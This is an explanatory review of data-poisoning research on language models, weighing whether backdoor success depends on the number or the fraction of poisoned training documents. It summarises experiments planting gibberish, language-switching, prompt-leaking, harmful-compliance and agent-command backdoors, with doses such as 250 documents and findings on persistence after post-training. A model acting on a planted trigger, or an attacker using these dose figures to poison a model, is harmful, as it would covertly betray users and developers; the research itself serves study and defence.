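# Number versus Fraction of Examples in Data Poisoning and Harmful Fine-Tuning of Language Models

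## Backdoors, data poisoning and the two ways of stating a dose

Data poisoning means placing examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Large language models have made the problem more pressing because developers train them on trillions of words and word fragments, more than anyone can read beforehand, and much of this text is copied from web pages that anyone can write or edit.

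Researchers can state the dose of a poisoning attack as the number of planted examples or as their percentage of the training data. For a dataset of fixed size, either measure will do. But datasets have grown enormously, and whether an attacker must plant more examples as they grow depends on whether the attack's success is determined by the number or the percentage.

### How a language model learns from text

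A language model is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. A small model has a few hundred million of them, and some large ones have over a trillion. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. Developers start with random parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they run a huge body of documents through the model and adjust the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This can take months for a large commercial model.

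Training software adjusts the model using batches of text, each containing passages from many documents. For each batch, it works out which direction to change each parameter to make that batch's text more probable, then shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. Each such shift is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size. A single document therefore affects the model only through the batch that contains it, which also contains much other text.

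A pretrained model can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. The developer first fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers or dangerous requests with refusals. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people or automatic checkers prefer. An attacker might poison either the pretraining or the post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, while pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to verify. Poisoning post-training data is therefore arguably less practical, though it is more potent.

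### What counts as poison

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, or a circumstance such as the topic of the conversation. Without it, a backdoored model behaves like any other, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. NIST contrasts backdoors with "availability" attacks, which damage a model's overall performance. Developers can usually catch these by monitoring standard accuracy figures.

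Researchers mostly plant harmless stand-ins for the behaviours they worry about. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses two in pretraining. One makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger (a denial-of-service backdoor), and the other makes it switch from English to German. Experimenters can check for both during pretraining, which they could not do with a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers. A model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse anything, so its compliance with a dangerous request would not show that the backdoor worked.

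Some poisoning needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also planted a preference for one product over its rival that was meant to show up for every user who asked. Harmful fine-tuning, which removes a model's trained refusals, often works without a trigger.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, separate data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure. The distinction matters for doses because an attacker who controls training can repeat or reweight the poisoned examples, which a data poisoner cannot do after supplying them.

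The training examples that the attacker did not supply are the clean data. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples or documents. The poison fraction, which much of the literature calls the poisoning rate, is the poisoned part of the training data divided by the whole. Fendley and colleagues write it as

$$PR = \frac{|\mathcal{D}^{train}_{p}|}{|\mathcal{D}^{train}|}$$

where the numerator is the size of the poisoned set and the denominator the size of the full training set. Size can mean examples or tokens, and the two can give different percentages if poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest. Pretraining studies generally use tokens. One more term is useful: the threshold count is the poison count at which a model reliably learns a given behaviour in a given setup.

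### Measuring whether a backdoor took

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. On its own, it can be very misleading. For example, a model that answers every prompt in German, with or without the trigger, has a 100% attack success rate on the language-switching backdoor. This model has no backdoor, and the first user would notice its fault.

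Souly and colleagues therefore report two further figures. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally; the all-German model would score zero. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a similar-looking but wrong trigger. It is low when the backdoor fires at any odd phrase and not just at the attacker's. An attacker wants all three figures to be high, since a backdoor that fires at the wrong moment risks discovery.

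Gibberish calls for a different instrument, perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, $p_2$ the probability that it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. The formula amounts to one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. If three tokens had probabilities of a half, a quarter and an eighth, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent prose scores low, and random characters score very high.

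Zhang and colleagues had a separate model judge the outputs and counted any response with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish, which means that the average token had a probability below 1%. This let them report the share of gibberish responses, which is in effect an attack success rate. Souly and colleagues instead measured the average rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to a prompt, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. Both measures are sensible, but their numbers are not interchangeable. A perplexity rise of 400 also does not mean a backdoor twice as good as one of 200, because past a certain point the output is already gibberish.

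These figures may change if training continues past the poisoned data. Persistence means that the planted behaviour remains after later training on clean data, and experimenters test for it by repeating the measurements after that training.

### The Chinchilla rule

How much clean data surrounds the poison depends on how much text the developer uses, and for that there is a well-known rule of thumb. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to split a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted the resulting prediction error, or loss, with the formula

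$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows. The computing cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so with a fixed budget more of one means less of the other, and the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$.

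The fitted exponents are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. With $\alpha = \beta$, the ratio is $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, which is 20 for an exponent of about 0.35 and $B$ about 2.85 times $A$. This gives the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their prediction.

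The choice between count and fraction matters a great deal for poisoning because, under the Chinchilla rule, training data grows in step with model size. Earlier models were not trained this way. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and a Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion, each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. If developers had kept using about that much data, a given percentage of it would have stayed the same quantity of text however large the models became, and the choice would have made little practical difference.

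### Working the arithmetic

If a model with $N$ parameters is trained on about $20N$ tokens, then $k$ poisoned documents averaging $s$ tokens each make up a fraction of about $ks/20N$ of its training data. A fixed number of poisoned documents is therefore a smaller fraction of the data for a larger model, and keeping the fraction constant requires increasing the number in proportion to $N$.

In the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues, the smallest dose that worked reliably was 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a model of 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for a model of 13 billion. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments at 0.1%, which for the larger model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same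 length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a fraction | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.00003% | about 830,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the count stays fixed at 250 documents. Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so their experiments don't confirm that 250 would be enough for the larger model in that row.

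If anything, the table understates the gap, since developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), the open research model OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount, and Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, more than 10 times the Chinchilla amount. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens are about three parts in a hundred million. A dose of 0.1% would require nearly nine million poisoned documents.

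Chinchilla trained on batches of 1.5 million tokens, which doubled to 3 million midway through the run, so it took between 600,000 and 700,000 gradient steps in total. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the run, all but about 250 of those steps would contain no poison. Each poisoned document would make up about a thousandth of the text in its batch, or half that after the batch size doubled. It is understandable that people assumed so little poison would have no lasting effect.

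If a poisoning attack needs a fixed fraction of the training data, the number of poisoned documents it requires grows in proportion to the corpus, so adding clean text gives some protection. The largest models would then be the hardest to poison. At a threshold of 0.1%, for example, an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, adding clean text gives no protection. A larger corpus would even help the attacker, as Souly and colleagues note, because it offers more places to plant the same few hundred documents. The required number might well fall between these cases, rising with the amount of clean data but much more slowly than in proportion.

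### Why a dataset of fixed size cannot settle the question

Studies before 2025 mostly stated doses as percentages, probably in part because of habits inherited from earlier work on classifiers. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, trace the field's vocabulary to that work. A percentage is often the natural unit for attacks meant to make a classifier less accurate overall, because the poisoned examples have to outweigh clean ones on nearly every kind of input. NIST observes that an attacker who only mislabels examples may need to poison a large percentage of the samples to do this. A backdoor needs far fewer poisoned examples, because hardly any clean examples contain the trigger.

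Studies that stated the dose as a percentage usually kept the size of the training set fixed, so the fraction and the number of poisoned tokens changed together. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. They lowered the dose for the gibberish backdoor from 0.1% to 0.0001% in tenfold steps, and found that the backdoor worked and survived post-training at 0.001% and above. On 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens, so the result fits equally well with an attacker needing 0.001% of the data or needing one million tokens. On a 15-trillion-token corpus, the attacker would need 150 million tokens under the first reading and still one million under the second.

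Varying the size of the model did not separate number from fraction either, because every model trained on the same amount of clean text. The design is understandable, since Zhang and colleagues were mainly asking whether poison survives post-training, and pretraining even one model is expensive. The standard plot of an attack's efficiency, attack success rate against poisoning rate, has the same problem if all its points come from one dataset. One could then relabel the horizontal axis in documents without changing anything else about the graph.

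A count of poisoned examples from a single dataset is just as ambiguous as a percentage from one. For example, Fendley and colleagues describe a study in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to shift a fine-tuned model's views. Souly and colleagues found that none of the earlier studies of post-training attacks they reviewed had examined the effect of varying the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

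Papers still state the dose as a percentage despite criticism of the practice. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), on poisoning models that reason step by step, reports that the attack success rate rose from zero on clean data to over 80% at a poisoning rate of 2%. That poisoning rate means 20 examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 but 2,000 in a set of 100,000, so a defender can learn little from it without knowing the size of the dataset.

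To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction, an experimenter has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping that number fixed, and see whether the backdoor weakens. In pretraining, this is expensive because it means training the same model several times on corpora of different sizes. Souly and colleagues did this with 72 models.

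## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus, with corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they did separate runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They repeated each of these 24 set-ups with three random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the initial parameter values, and this produced the 72 models.

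The backdoors made models produce gibberish after a trigger. At intervals throughout training, the experiments measured how much the trigger raised perplexity on 300 clean excerpts, so the data show when each backdoor appeared as well as the final result.

### The same 250 documents at every size

The backdoor failed in every set-up with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and at the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 on average. Souly and colleagues required a rise of 50 for success, so the results depend little on the exact threshold.

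The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, yet the attack worked on both with 250 poisoned documents and on neither with 100. A threshold set by the fraction of poisoned documents in the training data would not explain this result.

The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves with its summary that show the results over training in more detail. The table gives approximate readings from these curves for the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the Chinchilla amount of text. Multiplying the share of training completed by 250 gives the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on by then.

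| Parameters | Training tokens | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents by then | Rise late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

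The largest model began to produce gibberish after training on fewer poisoned documents than the smallest model did. If the smallest model needed about 190 poisoned documents in 12 billion tokens, the same fraction of the largest model's corpus would be about 4,100.

In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the model sees them twice as often over the course of training as in the runs with 250. All four curves stayed flat until 20 to 25% of the way through training, after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then climbed steeply together. Doubling the number of poisoned documents therefore made the backdoor appear much earlier in training without greatly changing how many documents it took. This also makes the failure at 100 documents look unsurprising, since those runs ended at about the number of poisoned documents where the other curves began to climb.

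With 250 documents, the smallest model's curve rose later and less than those of the other models in the table, but with 500 it was indistinguishable from them. The difference may be noise, since there were only three runs, or smaller models may need slightly more examples. In either case, dilution by clean text would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

### Separating clean data from model size

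The comparison across the four model sizes has a weakness, because the amount of clean training text increases with model size. More clean text might dilute the poison, but Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models also learn from fewer examples. These two effects could cancel out. If so, the threshold number of poisoned documents would be constant only because the models were trained by the Chinchilla rule, and the result would not hold for a small model trained on an enormous corpus.

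The runs on half and double the data address this by holding the model fixed. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 and 80 billion. Doubling the corpus with the same number of poisoned documents halves the poisoned fraction and doubles the average amount of clean text between poisoned documents.

In Anthropic's plots, the smaller model's perplexity rose after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents on all three corpora, and the 2-billion-parameter model's rose after roughly 100 to 200. If the threshold were a fixed fraction of the corpus, the smaller model would have needed four times as many documents on 24 billion tokens as on 6 billion, or 600 to 1,000. But the runs with 250 and 500 documents both worked on the 24-billion-token corpus.

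This is probably the study's best evidence that the fraction of poisoned documents doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds, because nothing changed except the amount of clean data. But that amount varied only fourfold, and "150 to 250" is a wide enough band that a modest dependence on corpus size could go unnoticed.

There is also some evidence that model size matters. The smaller model's largest corpus (24 billion tokens) is close in size to the 2-billion-parameter model's smallest (20 billion), and the larger model learned the backdoor somewhat sooner. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a much larger effect with a backdoor that makes an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, run a harmful command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% dose, so both the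 count and the fraction were the same for all three. After all post-training, they gave each model 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command. With the more effective of their two triggers, the averages were 13%, 52% and 93%.

So larger models may well be easier to poison with the same documents. The threshold could then be constant across the four Chinchilla-trained sizes partly because dilution and faster learning offset each other, with both effects small over the range Souly and colleagues tested.

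### Resuming training on Pythia

Pretraining from scratch takes too much compute to test many variations, so Souly and colleagues ran further experiments by resuming the training of an existing model partway through. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, part of a family of open research models whose developers published the training code and many intermediate checkpoints (saved states of the model). The checkpoints include the internal state of the training software, so a resumed run can continue almost exactly as the original would have.

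The full Pythia run takes 143,000 batches of 1,024 passages, each 2,048 tokens long. That is about 2.1 million tokens per batch and 300 billion in total, or 43 tokens per parameter.

The planted behaviour this time was a switch from English to German after the trigger. Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach because the model's output only has to collapse. To switch languages, the model must keep writing sensible text, which makes this behaviour a slightly better stand-in for the backdoors that people worry about. It is still simple, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on web text has the knowledge to perform it before any poisoning.

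The runs started from the checkpoint at 71,000 batches, about halfway through training, and varied two properties of the poisoned data. One was density, the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch, which was 10%, 25% or 50%. The other was spacing, with a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack success rates from all these mixtures rose along nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of poisoned examples trained on so far, even though runs with a lower poison fraction had trained on much more clean data by the time they reached the same number of poisoned examples.

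Souly and colleagues describe these runs inconsistently. They give the length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. They put the poison fractions at 0.1% to 5%, but the densities and spacings they list would make 2% to 50% of the passages poisoned. The curves overlap whichever figures are right, but the stated fifty-fold range of fractions deserves some caution.

#### Spacing

With the density held fixed, the number of poisoned examples the model needed did not visibly change whether the poisoned batches came one after another or with four clean batches between them. Four clean batches therefore evidently do not undo the effect of one poisoned batch.

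That is a mild test compared with real pretraining, where thousands of clean batches might separate one poisoned document from the next. The from-scratch runs are better evidence here because their poisoned documents were scattered at random throughout training.

#### Density

The model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same attack success rate when they made up 50% of a batch than when they made up 10%. This seems strange at first, since a denser batch exposes the model to more poisoned examples at once.

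Souly and colleagues propose, as an explanation, that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that putting more of the examples in each batch uses them up in fewer steps. A batch at 50% density holds 512 poisoned passages and one at 10% holds about 102. If the passages all teach the same association, they mostly push the parameters in the same direction, but the model still takes only one step per batch. The next batch can then correct whatever that step left unlearned. Five times as many examples in a step therefore produce much less than five times as much learning.

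The same data plotted by step fit this account fairly well. Attacks with denser batches reached a given success rate in only slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis for further work. They also expect the density effect to be irrelevant to realistic attacks, in which a batch would rarely contain more than one or two poisoned documents. If they are right about gradient steps, scattering a few hundred poisoned documents at random through an enormous corpus is about as efficient as any arrangement, because nearly every document falls in a separate step.

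#### Starting point

They also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison after training on more clean data. They took Pythia checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens of clean text) and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples. They used the low learning rate from batch 142,000 for all three, because developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and this alone could make later checkpoints slower to change.

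All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after four batches. Repeating the experiment with each checkpoint's original learning rate gave roughly the same number of batches, though results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier. A model trained on four times as much clean text was no more resistant. This experiment tests only the effect of clean data that comes before the poison, not clean data mixed in with it or following it. Continued clean training after the poisoning did slowly weaken the backdoor.

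The poisoned model would have been hard to detect with ordinary testing. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not change, and on eight standard benchmarks a poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one. Accuracy on prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger fell somewhat but recovered with further clean training.

Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, roughly sixteen times the 250 documents that were enough when training from scratch. The two set-ups differ in the planted behaviour, the learning rate and the arrangement of the poison, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is what one would expect if gradient steps matter more than examples. Within a given set-up, the experiments support a threshold count that hardly changes with the amount of clean data. The threshold can differ by more than an order of magnitude between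 set-ups, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

### How much dependence on corpus size the data allow

The from-scratch runs used only three different numbers of poisoned documents, and their successes and failures place the threshold between 100 and 250. The results would have been the same if the threshold had risen from 110 documents for the smallest corpus to 240 for the largest.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the threshold count $k$ grows as a power of the number of training tokens $D$:

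$$k \propto D^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the count alone matters, and with $\gamma = 1$ the fraction alone matters. The four Chinchilla-trained models cover corpora from 12 to 260 billion tokens. The threshold was above 100 at the lower end and no more than 250 at the upper end, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 21.7. Therefore

$$\gamma < \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7} \approx 0.30$$

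This rules out the fraction as the deciding quantity, but it doesn't establish a strictly constant count, and Souly and colleagues write "near-constant". The training curves make a $\gamma$ as high as 0.3 look unlikely, because the larger models' perplexity rose no later than the smaller models', counted in poisoned documents. But faster learning in larger models could hide some dilution in that comparison. The half and double runs, which don't have this problem, are compatible with a $\gamma$ of up to about 0.37, because the onset could have moved from 150 to 250 documents over the fourfold range and stayed within the plotted band.

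A weak dependence of this kind would only modestly increase the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. For a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, 127 times the largest tested, 250 documents would still be enough if the threshold stayed constant. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the threshold would be about 1,100. If the poison had to make up the same fraction of the corpus as in the 13-billion-parameter run, it would be about 32,000. The exponent could also change outside the tested range, and then none of these numbers would be a good guide.

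The experiments also don't establish whether the threshold should be counted in documents or tokens. The poisoned documents were all of broadly similar length, averaging 1,680 tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens rose with the number of documents. A threshold of 250 documents and a threshold of 420,000 tokens therefore fit the results equally well. The distinction matters when comparing studies whose documents differ in length.

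### The gap to the largest models

The largest run used 260 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model, smaller than the largest in the study, that was pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 17.5 trillion tokens for the main stage of pretraining alone, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of the two V4 models.

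| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Multiple of the 260 billion tested | Poisoned tokens per billion, for 420,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the 2025 study | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 | about 1,600 |
| LLM-jp-4 (smaller version) | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 40 | 40 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | 17.5 trillion | 67 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 127 | 13 |

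The experiments covered a roughly 22-fold range of corpus sizes across the Chinchilla-trained models. Extrapolating from there to DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers a range several times wider. In its summary, Anthropic acknowledges that "it remains unclear how far this trend will hold" as models grow.

The gap is in tokens per parameter as well as total tokens. LLM-jp-4 trained on more than 1,200 tokens per parameter, 60 times the Chinchilla ratio. The from-scratch runs reached at most 40, in the double-data runs, and Pythia reached 43. If the results across model sizes do reflect a balance between dilution and faster learning, dilution should win out in a small model trained on an enormous corpus, because the model has no extra capacity to make up for it. This could be tested with fairly little compute by training a 600-million-parameter model on a few hundred billion tokens with 250 or 500 poisoned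 documents.

The architectures also differ. Souly and colleagues trained dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and AliceAI-Foundation are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and AliceAI-Foundation uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion. It is unknown whether scattered poisoned documents train such a model as readily. Tokens from different documents may go to different experts and so reinforce each other less, or similar tokens may go to the same expert and so suffer less interference from other training data.

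The results may also not extend to larger batches. AliceAI-Foundation used batches of 33 million tokens for its main stage, or around 530,000 steps. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens would be about one part in 20,000 of such a batch, compared with one part in 1,250 of a Pythia batch. The Pythia experiments varied the density of poisoned documents in a batch only between 10% and 50%, so they don't show whether a document can become too small a part of its batch for the gradient step to count as a step on poisoned data. The backdoor also worked at the lower densities in the from-scratch runs, but those runs don't cover batches as large as AliceAI-Foundation's.

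### Whether harder behaviours follow the same rule

For poison that makes a language model worse in general, the fraction seems the more natural measure, as it is with classifiers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corpora with different poison fractions and compared each with a clean model of the same design and token budget. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poison fraction $\varepsilon$:

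$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants that change with model size and training progress. Under such a law, adding clean text reduces the damage. The comparisons used matched token budgets, so the fit alone does not separate the effect of count from that of fraction. The experiments also used larger doses than backdoor studies and did not measure backdoors. Still, a triggered behaviour could have a near-constant threshold even as clean text steadily dilutes the poison's other effects, which would help an attacker stay hidden.

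A more serious limitation is that the result may not extend to triggered behaviours that would do real harm. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex ones might need more data. Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found backdoors that insert flaws into code or get past safety training harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that a gibberish backdoor in models far below frontier size does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

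The closest thing to a test comes from Hu and colleagues, two of whom, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the 2025 study. Besides their main runs at 0.1%, they tried fixed numbers of poisoned documents in models of three sizes, each trained on a corpus proportional to its size. The table shows the results for the weaker of their two triggers, the only one they tried with 50,000 documents. Each figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command after all post-training. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

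| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the other trigger, 250 documents gave 0.0% at all three sizes, although that number had reliably made models produce gibberish. Using 2,500 documents also gave 0.0% at the two sizes tested, and 50,000 had only partial success.

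The documents in this study were much shorter, though, so comparing document counts is unfair if the number of tokens is what matters. The 2,500-document dose was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens at about 200 per document. The 250-document runs therefore had only about an eighth as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues used with the same number of documents. The 2,500-document runs are a closer match, with slightly more poisoned tokens than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. They reached no more than 1.4% even with 32 attempts per prompt, so the agent backdoor does seem to be much harder to plant.

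These runs can't show whether the harder behaviour has a fixed threshold at some higher count. With 50,000 documents, the success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.8% and then fell to 0.8% as model and corpus grew, which fits neither a constant count nor a constant fraction. Each cell comes from a single run, and single runs are very noisy. In the main runs at 0.1%, three seeds of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same trigger gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%. Testing whether the threshold changes with corpus size would require repeating the design of the 2025 study with this behaviour, several seeds and doses well above 50,000 documents.

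The two studies also took their measurements at different stages, Souly and colleagues testing for gibberish during and immediately after pretraining, and Hu and colleagues testing for the agent backdoor after turning the model into an agent. Testing for the agent backdoor much sooner would not have been useful, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format in which the trigger appears, and even at 0.1% it rarely produced the command. The zeros at 250 documents could therefore mean that the model never learned the association, or that it did and post-training on clean data suppressed it.

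## Experiments on whether a pretraining backdoor survives later training

The finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor applies to models at the end of pretraining, but developers post-train models before releasing them. If the attacker has no access to post-training, the model takes thousands of gradient steps on clean data, which may weaken the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned documents for the backdoor to last until release. That number could be much larger than the number needed to create the backdoor, and it could depend differently on corpus size. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, and Anthropic lists surviving post-training among the obstacles an attacker still faces.

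### Four planted behaviours and what remained of them

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2024 study around this problem. They put every poisoned model through clean post-training, first with supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe answers to dangerous requests, then with preference training, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one.

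They planted four behaviours in separate models, each by poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens. One was the gibberish backdoor. Another made the model repeat its whole prompt after the trigger, which would leak any confidential instructions in it. A third made the model comply with dangerous requests after the trigger. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for some product.

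Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if it had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of the four behaviours met this lenient standard, but the sizes of their effects differed greatly. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Under a hand-written extraction attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. Planting beliefs consistently shifted which of two answers had the higher probability under the model.

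Compliance with dangerous requests did not persist. With the trigger, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, though the trigger still often made them respond with incoherent text. Safety training may have overwritten the planted compliance, or the models may have been too weak to learn it properly, since they had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run of that model family.

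Compliance with dangerous requests is also the only one of the four behaviours that the post-training data directly opposed. The safety examples trained the model to answer such requests safely, while presumably nothing in the clean data trained it to stop producing gibberish after a particular string. This would explain why the crude gibberish backdoor outlasted the more dangerous compliance backdoor.

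Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training at a million poisoned tokens but not clearly at 100,000. In the fixed-count experiments, models learned a gibberish backdoor by the end of pretraining from 420,000 poisoned tokens but not from about 168,000. The ranges for surviving post-training and for learning the backdoor overlap, so post-training may only slightly raise the number of poisoned tokens needed for this behaviour. The comparison is rough because the studies used different documents, models and measures.

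### Decay during further clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured the decay of their language-switching backdoor in Pythia. In one test, they took the checkpoint at 142,000 batches, trained it on five batches of poisoned examples, and then continued on clean data for the 995 batches left in the original schedule, about 2.1 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so the backdoor lost about as much between 100 and 1,000 clean batches as between 10 and 100. The backdoor was weaker at the end but still present.

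This test used the learning rate from the very end of pretraining, when clean batches change the model least, so decay might well be faster earlier on. In another test, Souly and colleagues poisoned the halfway checkpoint with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more batches. All three backdoors weakened, at different speeds. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. A high success rate right after poisoning therefore doesn't reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues declined to say what makes a backdoor more durable.

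Slow forgetting also matters to whether an attack depends on the number or the fraction of poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a corpus, the average stretch of clean text between them is the size of the corpus divided by 251. That gap is about 48 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about a billion for the 13-billion-parameter one. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, it would be about 130 billion, far beyond the 6 billion or so tokens of clean training in the Pythia tests. If the logarithmic decay continued, going from a billion to 130 billion would add only about two more drops of the same size. If forgetting sped up over longer gaps, the number of poisoned documents needed would start to rise with the size of the corpus.

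### Fine-tuning against a known behaviour

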